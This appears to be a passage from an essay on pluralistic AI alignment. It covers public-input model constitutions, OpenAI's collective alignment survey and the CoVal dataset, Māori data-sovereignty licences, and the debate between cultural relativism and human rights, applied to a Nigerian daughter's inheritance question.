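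The model's answers were 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to the survey answers of Americans in every political group, from very conservative to very liberal, probably because the model declined to give opinions more often. The public may have wanted this, since many of the public's principles call for objectivity, but it would count as a failure on a test that rewards models for sharing the public's opinions.

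Some principles in the public constitution had side effects. One favours answers that show learning and improvement, and when someone asked the public model whether it could learn new things, it wrongly claimed to learn continuously. The model also declined to write a very scary story, in line with a principle that favours the least scary answer.

The biggest loss for other cultures was that the public constitution has no principles against offending people from non-Western or less wealthy societies, while Anthropic's version had four. The researchers put a statement about respecting non-Western perspectives to the vote, but it didn't make the final list. The participants had no particular reason to think about users abroad. Giving the public in one country more say through a vote can leave people elsewhere with less protection.

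### OpenAI's survey in 19 countries

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to include more countries. The company recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries, including India, Kenya, Mexico and Japan, though about a third lived in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their own language. Each person ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 requests on which people might reasonably disagree.

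OpenAI also had a model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec, the company's rules for its models. People agreed with that ranking about 80 per cent of the time. This figure may overstate support for the Spec, because the ranking model had been trained on human preferences and may have used them to fill gaps in the rules. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

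Researchers and models then turned the shared preferences into proposed changes to the Spec. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. It didn't check the final proposals with the participants, and it left their disagreements for later research.

*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) published more of that disagreement. For each of 986 requests, participants rated what an answer should do or avoid on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own criteria. The full dataset keeps about 15,000 criteria, including ones that conflict. If 70 per cent of people rate a criterion 6 and 30 per cent rate it −6, its average is 2.4. A model still gains by following the majority, but less than if everyone had rated the criterion 6.

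A shorter version keeps no more than four compatible, highly rated criteria per request, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny, the marriage of one man to several women, in rural Senegal. In the full version, some participants wanted no moral or religious commentary, while others wanted the answer to discuss men's power over women or to explain the Islamic context. The criteria in the shorter version are a neutral tone, cited economic advantages, simple analogies and a mention of gender equality, with nothing about the Islamic context.

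Few rural Senegalese are likely to have taken part, because participants had to read English and Senegal's official language is French. The criteria therefore mostly show how outsiders think a model should discuss Senegal.

The two versions predicted the crowd's overall ranking of new answers about equally well, at 75 and 76 per cent. Like the matching scores used to judge survey-trained models, this measure favours majority views, so it can't show what the dissenters lost.

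### Māori control of recordings

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori radio station in the far north of New Zealand, used its recordings of Māori-speaking elders to build its own speech-recognition system instead of giving the recordings to a large technology company. According to McGill Library's *Indigenous Rights and Data Sovereignty*, it has spent 30 years collecting them, with special attention to dialects that are poorly recorded elsewhere. *Maori text to speech model spurns big techs values* (2026) reports that the system is 92 per cent accurate for Māori and 82 per cent for bilingual speech.

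Māori tradition has no concept of owning such material, but without a licence a company could take it. Te Hiku therefore wrote one based on *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship. Mahelona (2022), who helps run the station, writes in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages* that under the licence's principles any use must benefit the community the data came from, and that nobody may use the data or software for surveillance, discrimination or persecution. Kukutai (2024) adds that the licence for Te Hiku's speech software forbids using it to build collections of Māori language data.

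The licence also allows for disagreement. Under Te Hiku Media's terms for a transcription tool, whoever uploads a recording remains its guardian. If seven of ten tribal radio stations wanted to share their recordings with an AI company, the other three could still withhold theirs. However, a station may hold recordings of elders whose families disagree with it, which raises the question of who has the standing to represent a group.

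A university project faces that question with a synthetic Māori voice. Its researcher, Keegan, has not released the model publicly and is discussing guardianship with the three tribes of Katipa, the woman whose voice it appears to reproduce. Keegan thinks the tribes, not the university, should be the guardians.

A licence over recordings can't stop a company from training a model on other Māori-language material online. Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License* links to the station's criticism of Whisper, OpenAI's multilingual speech model, as a case of colonisation. The licence also doesn't determine how a chatbot describes Māori customs or advises a Māori teenager. If communities withhold good material, chatbots may rely even more on what outsiders have written about them.

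### Who can refuse and who can revise

| Project | Who can refuse | Who can revise the result |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Participants, who had 14 days to withdraw their data | Developers, who choose how to use the ratings |
| Reward models for seven countries | Nobody on behalf of a country | Whoever retrains the models |
| Collective Constitutional AI | People could decline to take part, but not stop the training | The researchers and Anthropic |
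| OpenAI's survey | People could decline to take part; OpenAI could reject their proposals | OpenAI |
| Te Hiku's licences | The guardians of the recordings | Te Hiku, which reserves the right to change its licence |

In the projects that collected votes or ratings, the public gave opinions, but the developers decided whether to act on them. Kirk and colleagues admit that they couldn't give participants any power over the models people use, and that the people whose feedback improves such models rarely share in the profits. PRISM paid its participants £9 an hour, whereas Te Hiku's licence requires continuing benefits for the community.

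Voting is still better suited than licensing to deciding how a chatbot should answer, because a licence covers only how data is used. A developer could give voters more power by promising in advance to adopt any rule that passes a stated threshold, publishing the objections, and letting the same people judge the trained model's answers before release. A small minority could still lose every vote, so it would need protection that doesn't depend on its size.

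## Whether local norms should bind, and who speaks for a culture

The usual proposal for protecting minorities regardless of their size is a set of rights that everyone has, whatever the local majority thinks. Others argue that each society's own norms should govern its members and that outsiders shouldn't override them. Developers can't avoid this dispute, because people ask chatbots about matters that societies settle differently.

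Suppose a woman in south-eastern Nigeria writes that her father has died without a will. Her brothers say that under Igbo custom only sons inherit family land. She asks whether she should claim a share.

### Relativism and non-interference

The fact that families in one place leave land to their sons doesn't show that the practice is right for them, or that nobody else should object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) treats these as separate positions. Descriptive relativism holds that societies disagree deeply about morality. Metaethical relativism holds that moral judgements are true or justified only relative to the standards of some group. Tolerance is a supposed duty not to interfere with people whose moral views one rejects. Anthropologists can test the descriptive claim by observation, but it doesn't establish the metaethical one, because when two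 societies disagree, one might be right or both might be mistaken.

Metaethical relativists also have trouble deciding which group's standards count. The woman is Igbo, Nigerian and perhaps Catholic, and those groups may treat inheritance differently. If the right answer depends on the standards of "her society", somebody has to choose the society before she can have an answer. Dissidents are another difficulty, because they seem to be wrong by definition unless the relativist appeals to a society's deeper principles instead of its current opinions.

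The American Anthropological Association made the best-known attempt to derive respect for cultures from the differences between them. Its *Statement on Human Rights* (1947), written while the United Nations was preparing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, warned that the declaration might express only the values of Western Europe and America. The Statement argued that people develop their personalities through their culture, so respect for individuals requires respect for cultures. It also argued that science has no method for ranking cultures, and that values are relative to the culture they come from. On this account, a person is free only when living "as his society defines freedom". If Igbo society defined a daughter's freedom as excluding land, a daughter denied land would have no grounds for complaint.

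Where a state oppresses its citizens or attacks weaker peoples, the statement suggested appealing to the citizens' own underlying cultural values, so it wasn't meant to excuse every government. Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), a set of lecture notes, raises an objection. If outsiders may use their own values in deciding to call on Germans to reject Nazism, why may they not use those values to act more directly?

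In *Interlude*, a chapter of a 1972 book on ethics, the British philosopher Bernard Williams found a contradiction in the popular form of relativism. Its proponents claim that "right" can only mean "right for a given society", and conclude that people in one society do wrong to interfere with the values of another. But this conclusion applies to everybody, whatever their own society's values, so it uses "wrong" in a sense that the first claim rules out. A consistent relativist can say only that non-interference is right for a particular society, and interference might be right for a society of missionaries.

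Williams also asked readers to imagine actual confrontations, such as Cortés and his men seeing human sacrifices in Mexico. The objection that the sacrifices were none of their business, because they had no right to be there, relies on a moral judgement meant to hold for everyone, and that judgement doesn't settle what they should have done. A burglar who finds the owner of the house trying to murder somebody isn't obliged to ignore it because he is trespassing.

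One way to repair the argument from relativism to tolerance is to add a moral principle. The philosopher David Wong proposed that people shouldn't interfere with others unless they could justify the interference to them. If relativism is true, these justifications will often fail because the two sides share too few standards, so the principle forbids more interference. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, the principle was already a principle of tolerance, and a society that rejects it has no reason to be tolerant. People who want AI companies to defer to local norms therefore have to argue for deference directly instead of deriving it from relativism.

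### Reasons for deference

The strongest argument for deference to local norms is self-determination. Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka (1998), in *Human Rights and Ethnocultural Justice*, shows how a state can respect every individual right and still subdue a people. It can settle outsiders on a minority's land until they outnumber the minority, redraw boundaries so that the minority never wins a vote, and run schools and courts only in the majority's language. Officials have used the language of rights to justify such policies. Some destroyed traditional councils because the councils were unelected, although these may have given minority members more influence than voting in elections they were bound to lose. Until 1960, Canadian law let Indians vote only if they gave up their Indian status.

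Kymlicka also thinks the usual contrast between individualist Westerners and communal minorities is hypocritical. Western governments restrict immigration to protect their own language and institutions, but many of their citizens object when a minority wants similar limits on who settles in its territory. The people who decide how a chatbot answers are often in another country, and Nigerians can't vote them out, although a chatbot doesn't redraw boundaries.

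Imposing values can also do harm even when the values are good. According to the 1947 statement, exploitation and the loss of independence had already begun to demoralise colonised peoples, and colonial rulers made this worse by dismissing their religions as superstition. The statement argued that people cannot develop fully while the powerful keep telling them that their group's way of life is inferior. A model can do a little of this through tone alone, for example by calling the brothers' custom backward before explaining the law.

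Outsiders are also often ignorant. Williams conceded that many people have interfered without understanding what they saw, and that a practice may be connected to far more of a society than a visitor can see. A son who inherits the land may also take on the duty of housing his widowed mother and any sister who leaves her husband. A woman who sues her brothers might win a field but lose the only people who would take her in. The model has no way to check whether this is true of her family, and it faces no consequences if its advice is bad.

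These arguments are about who should intervene and how, not whether the brothers are right. Kymlicka gives the example of American Indian tribal leaders, many of whom endorse the individual rights in the American constitution but don't want the federal Supreme Court to review tribal decisions. That court, which he calls "the court of their conquerors", upheld the seizure of their land. Many would accept international monitoring of their own record if it also covered the government's respect for their treaties. Similarly, a Nigerian may believe in equal inheritance and still object to an American company promoting it.

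The case for deferring to local norms is weaker when a member of the group asks the question. Telling a woman about her own country's law is very different from sending a governor to change it.

### Human rights standards for companies

The usual alternative to local norms is international human rights law. Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, protects the right to hold opinions without interference. It also protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, "regardless of frontiers". A government may restrict that freedom only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals.

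The covenant's exception for "morals" could let local norms back in. The Human Rights Committee, the experts who monitor the covenant, wrote in General Comment 34 (2011) that moral ideas come from many traditions, so a restriction in the name of morals must not rest on principles drawn exclusively from one of them. By that standard, a government could hardly ban discussion of daughters' inheritance just because one group's custom excludes them. The committee also expressed concern about laws against insulting monarchs, such as the one Gemini cited when it refused a request about Thailand's king.

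The covenant binds only states that have joined it. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, also cover companies but aren't legally binding. Under Principle 23, a company should comply with the law wherever it operates and respect internationally recognised human rights. When the two conflict, it should look for ways to honour the principles behind those rights. According to the official commentary, it should do so as far as circumstances allow and be able to demonstrate its efforts.

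Suppose a government forbids chatbots to "undermine family traditions" and a company wants to keep operating there. Under Principle 23, the company could ask for the exact legal text, interpret it as narrowly as a court might accept, and apply the restriction only in that country. It could also tell users that it has left something out, as OpenAI has promised to do in its consumer products. But a company could use the phrase "as far as circumstances allow" to excuse a great deal. The principles don't specify how much a company may leave out before it should withdraw from a country, and withdrawal might leave users with only a state-approved model.

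Article 19 gives the woman in Nigeria a strong claim to see the law and the arguments on both sides, but no claim to be told what to do. Other articles of the covenant bear more directly on her case. Article 3 promises men and women equal enjoyment of the covenant's rights, and Article 26 promises them equal protection of the law. But her brothers could cite Article 27, which protects the right of minorities to enjoy their own culture, so an appeal to human rights doesn't remove the conflict.

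The standard objection is that such rights themselves come from a particular culture. Kymlicka quotes the legal scholar Shelley Wright, who reports the view of many non-Western and feminist scholars that human rights grew out of a white, male, middle-class European culture and may not meet the needs of anyone else. History partly supports this view. When the UN adopted the Universal Declaration in 1948, it had only 58 members, and most Africans still lived under colonial rule.

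The origin of an idea doesn't determine who can use it. Hansa Mehta, India's delegate, is widely credited with changing "all men are born free and equal" to "all human beings" in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 1995 a UN conference in Beijing agreed that states must protect women's rights whatever their political, economic or cultural systems. Okin (1998), in *Feminism and Multiculturalism*, attributes that wording to thousands of activists from poorer countries who were tired of hearing culture used as an excuse.

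Anthropologists have changed their minds too. The American Anthropological Association declared in 1999 that it has a duty to oppose any culture or society that denies its own members the chance to realise their humanity. *Cultural Relativism 2.0* (Brown, 2008) reports that few anthropologists still hold the comprehensive form of relativism, and argues that relativism works better as a rule of thumb for taking unfamiliar views seriously. The association's *2020 Statement on Anthropology and Human Rights* (2020) tries to keep part of both positions, holding that rights belong to everybody but that no jurisdiction should impose its own interpretation of them on another. A company would find this hard to follow, because its model can't answer the woman without relying on some interpretation.

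### Women and dissenters within a group

People who argue for protecting a culture often treat its members as if they all wanted the same thing. Political theorists use the term "internal minorities" for members who have less power in a group or who reject its dominant norms. Okin argues that women are the largest internal minority. The laws that religious and cultural minorities most want to control usually concern marriage, divorce, custody and inheritance, so a right to keep "our practices" affects women and girls far more than men and boys. Much of the control over women and girls also takes place at home, without any formal rule that a court could strike down.

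As evidence, Okin cites a paper by Sebastian Poulter on minority customs and English law. A few of its examples are unrelated to gender, such as Sikh men who wanted an exemption from motorcycle helmet rules. The vast majority concern matters such as child marriage, forced marriage and divorce rules that favour men. Most of the court cases began when a woman or girl claimed that her group's practices violated her rights. These cases show that the conflict is real, but not how common it is within these groups, because law reports cover only disputes that reach court.

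Some of Okin's critics worry about who would intervene. Spinner-Halev (2001), in *Feminism, Multiculturalism, Oppression*, distinguishes oppressed groups from others. He argues that an Israeli parliament with a Jewish majority can reasonably reduce the power of Jewish religious leaders over marriage, but that it is another matter for the same parliament to rewrite Muslim family law. Sassen, in *Culture Beyond Gender*, adds that men and women in a minority may both feel oppressed by the society around them, and that reducing this discrimination could reduce the demand for group rights. Bhabha, in *Liberalism's Sacred Cow*, objects that Okin's plan to consult younger women, because older ones may have a stake in the system, smacks of "divide and rule". These replies explain why some women may prefer reform from within to rescue by people they distrust, but they don't show that the women are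 content.

In *Multicultural Citizenship* (1995), Kymlicka separates two kinds of group rights. External protections shield a group from decisions by the larger society, for example by reserving land or funding schools in its language. Internal restrictions let a group limit its own members' basic liberties, for example by punishing people who leave its religion. Kymlicka generally supports the protections and opposes the restrictions. He is more cautious about forcing liberal rules on Indigenous peoples and other nations that a larger state has absorbed, but in his 1998 paper he sees no reason to exempt their governments from human rights. He wants an impartial body to judge both those governments and the states around them.

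The brothers' rule shows how hard the line can be to draw. They might say that daughters marry into other families, so leaving land to sons keeps it out of strangers' hands. That sounds like protection against outsiders, but it works by restricting the family's daughters. Halley makes a related objection in *Culture Constrains*, that Kymlicka rules out only deliberate restrictions and treats side effects on members' rights as less serious. Okin thinks the test misses most discrimination because it covers only formal rules. If it also covered the home, she argues, virtually no culture would pass, including Western ones. Her description is convincing, but a state that enforced equality inside every household would need frightening powers.

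In *Are There Any Cultural Rights?* (1992), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas argues that minorities should get no special rights or subsidies, but that the wider society should leave them alone, even if they treat their members illiberally, as long as members are free to leave. In one of his examples, a family pressures a daughter into marriage. The community may try to live by its customs, but if she appeals to the state, the state should annul the marriage. This view is attractive because no official has to decide which cultures are good enough.

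Okin replies that a family can do a lot to stop a daughter from reaching a court, and that people who have learned since childhood to think little of themselves may accept almost anything. Kymlicka, in *Liberal Theories of Multiculturalism*, describes the resulting dispute about what leaving requires. Kukathas requires only a legal right to leave. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds knowledge of the alternatives and the skills to succeed elsewhere. Okin also wants governments to act against sexist practices that make leaving impossible in practice.

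In any case, a right to leave wouldn't give the woman in Nigeria what she wants, which is a share of the land and a seat at the next family wedding. She isn't trying to get away from her family or from being Igbo.

### Who selects "the culture"

These theorists argue over how much power "the culture" should have, but the Indian-born philosopher Uma Narayan asks how anyone came to know what it was. In *Essence of Culture and a Sense of History* (1998), she argues that the traditions people present as essential to a culture are often selected by its powerful members and by outsiders. Her best-known example is *sati*, the burning of a widow on her husband's funeral pyre, which only some Hindu communities ever practised. British officials who debated banning it treated it as an Indian tradition with a basis in scripture, and some Indian nationalists later made it a symbol of Indian womanhood.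 The two groups disagreed about its value, but both helped to make it seem essential to Indian culture.

Narayan uses the term "selective labelling" for the way powerful people describe the changes they like as compatible with their culture and the ones they dislike as betrayal. Hindu nationalists, for example, have broadcast their message on television without worrying that television is a Western import, while dismissing feminism as one. Outsiders also describe cultures selectively. A description of "Western culture" as devoted to liberty and equality leaves out slavery and colonial rule.

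Ordinary research can produce the same result without bad intentions. *What, if Anything, is Moral Relativism?* (2005), an article in the magazine *sof*, points out that an anthropologist whose informants are all men may not think to ask whether the women are happy. Colonial officials in much of Africa learned customary law largely from chiefs and male elders, then wrote it down as the rule for everyone. Kymlicka concludes that members of a group who demand their human rights often want a say in interpreting its traditions, and that leaders who call the demand foreign may be protecting their own position.

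Nigerian law supports this reading of the woman's case. In 2014, Nigeria's Supreme Court ruled for the daughter who brought *Ukeje v Ukeje*, holding that the Igbo custom of excluding daughters from their father's estate violates the constitution's ban on discrimination. Many families still follow the custom, but a chatbot that tells the woman "in your culture, daughters don't inherit" leaves out the daughter who sued, the Nigerian judges who agreed with her, and families that had already stopped excluding daughters.

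Narayan's argument applies to reformers as well. A model that relied only on judgments and English-language articles from Lagos would also be selective, and might leave out women who think the old arrangement served them well. People can still describe cultures, but the argument gives them things to check, such as who supplied the account, who disputes it and how long the practice has really existed.

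### Advice that reaches millions

A chatbot differs from the states, courts and councils of elders that political theorists wrote about. It can't enforce its advice, but it may give much the same answer to every daughter who asks, whereas an aunt, a priest and a lawyer will probably give the woman three different answers. Suppose 100,000 women ask, and slightly slanted wording persuades one in 20 of them not to claim. Those 5,000 women can't tell that the others received the same wording.

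A model can also reinforce the selection that Narayan describes. It is trained on written text, and men with schooling and authority wrote much of what exists about customary law. If students and journalists publish its summaries, later models may train on them, and the elders' version will appear to have more sources than it really has.

Despite its flaws, Kymlicka's distinction between protecting a group from outside pressure and restricting its own members is useful to developers. Adaptation that protects a group, such as supporting its language or accurately describing how it lost its land, needs little justification. Adaptation that encourages members to obey their group's norms needs much more, because it adds to the pressure they already face. A rule such as "respect local family values" could have either effect, so developers should test it on questions from daughters as well as fathers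 to find out which.

Kukathas's position also applies to chatbots, though he didn't write it with them in mind. If a group's authority depends on its members' freedom to leave, members have to be able to find out what their rights are and where else they could live. A chatbot can tell a woman this privately, which matters because Okin's main worry is what families do out of public view. A company that removed this information out of respect for a culture would weaken one of the best arguments for leaving that culture alone.

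The arguments for deference still affect how the model should answer. It could ask what her brothers have promised her and whether her mother depends on them. It could also mention mediation and local women's legal aid before lawsuits, and avoid contempt for people she may love. According to another article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a culture can matter greatly to people without all of its practices being good.

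None of this identifies a person or body with the authority to speak for all Igbo people. A developer could rely on a state's list of values or a public vote, but the authority of each is also disputed. The developer could instead design the model's answers to reflect disagreement.

### One inheritance question, three designs

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) describe three such designs in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*. A model with "Overton pluralism" gives the whole range of reasonable answers in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions a public considers acceptable. A model with "steerable pluralism" answers from whatever perspective the user or developer chooses. A model with "distributional pluralism" gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it. In an early test on survey questions, the distribution of several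 models' answers was further from that of human populations after the usual alignment training than before.

Under the first design, the woman would read several views, with reasons for each: that she should claim her share, because she is as much her father's child as her brothers are; that the land should stay with the sons, because they carry on the family and look after its dependants; or that she should settle for a house or money. This serves her well if she has time to think, but badly if the burial is tomorrow and she needs to know whether to give her brothers the signature they want.

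The design also depends on who decides what is reasonable. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is some evidence for it but no proof, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. A century ago, equal inheritance might have failed the second test in many places, and views that only a few people hold still fail it. The model should state the Supreme Court's ruling as a fact about Nigerian law, separately from the list of opinions, because presenting it as one side's view would create false balance. Some defenders of the custom would feel misrepresented however fairly the model described them, because they don't think inheritance is a matter for a daughter to weigh up.

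With the second design, she could ask for the view of an Igbo elder, a Catholic priest or a women's rights lawyer. That respects her judgement as long as she makes the choice and knows the options. If the system instead infers "Igbo, 34, rural" and chooses a perspective for her, it may give her the view she is questioning. This design helps people least when they haven't made up their minds.

It can also harm someone who isn't in the conversation. Suppose her eldest brother asks the same model, set to a traditional view, how to explain to his sister that the land isn't hers. The model gives him a fluent argument for the custom, and perhaps a letter for her to sign. If it treats the ruling as part of one perspective and leaves it out, he may never learn that the court has rejected the rule, and she may lose her claim to the land.

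To illustrate the third design, suppose the region has equal numbers of men and women, and 80 per cent of the men and 40 per cent of the women think land should go only to sons. If the model mirrored the whole population, 600 of every 1,000 daughters would get advice to leave the land to their brothers, and 400 to claim a share. If it mirrored only women, those numbers would be reversed. The developer's choice of population therefore changes the advice for 200 women in every 1,000, though nothing in their cases has changed.

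| Design | What the woman gets | Whom it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Range of reasonable views | Several answers with reasons | Those who need a decision now, or whose view falls outside the range |
| Chosen view | One answer from one perspective | The undecided, and relatives affected by somebody else's choice |
| Population's spread | One answer, drawn in proportion to opinion | Whoever gets an answer that doesn't fit her case |

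Mirroring the population preserves the minority's view across thousands of conversations, which the fine-tuned survey models often failed to do. But each woman has only one conversation, so two sisters who asked about the same field on the same evening could get opposite advice and have no way to find out why. Sorensen and colleagues see this design as useful mainly for simulating or studying a population, which seems right.

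The designs work better together than alone. The model could first explain the law and any deadline to the woman and warn her not to sign anything yet, whatever perspective she or anyone else has chosen. It could then present the range of views, including those of daughters who claimed their share and daughters who decided not to. If she then wants to hear the case as an elder would put it, the model can present it that way without hiding the rest. It should give her brother the same legal facts when he asks.

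This arrangement favors the view that a daughter is entitled to know her rights and decide for herself. An elder who thinks the family should decide could fairly call that a foreign value, or at least not his. But withholding the ruling from her would also favor one side, and she would have no way of knowing it had been withheld.
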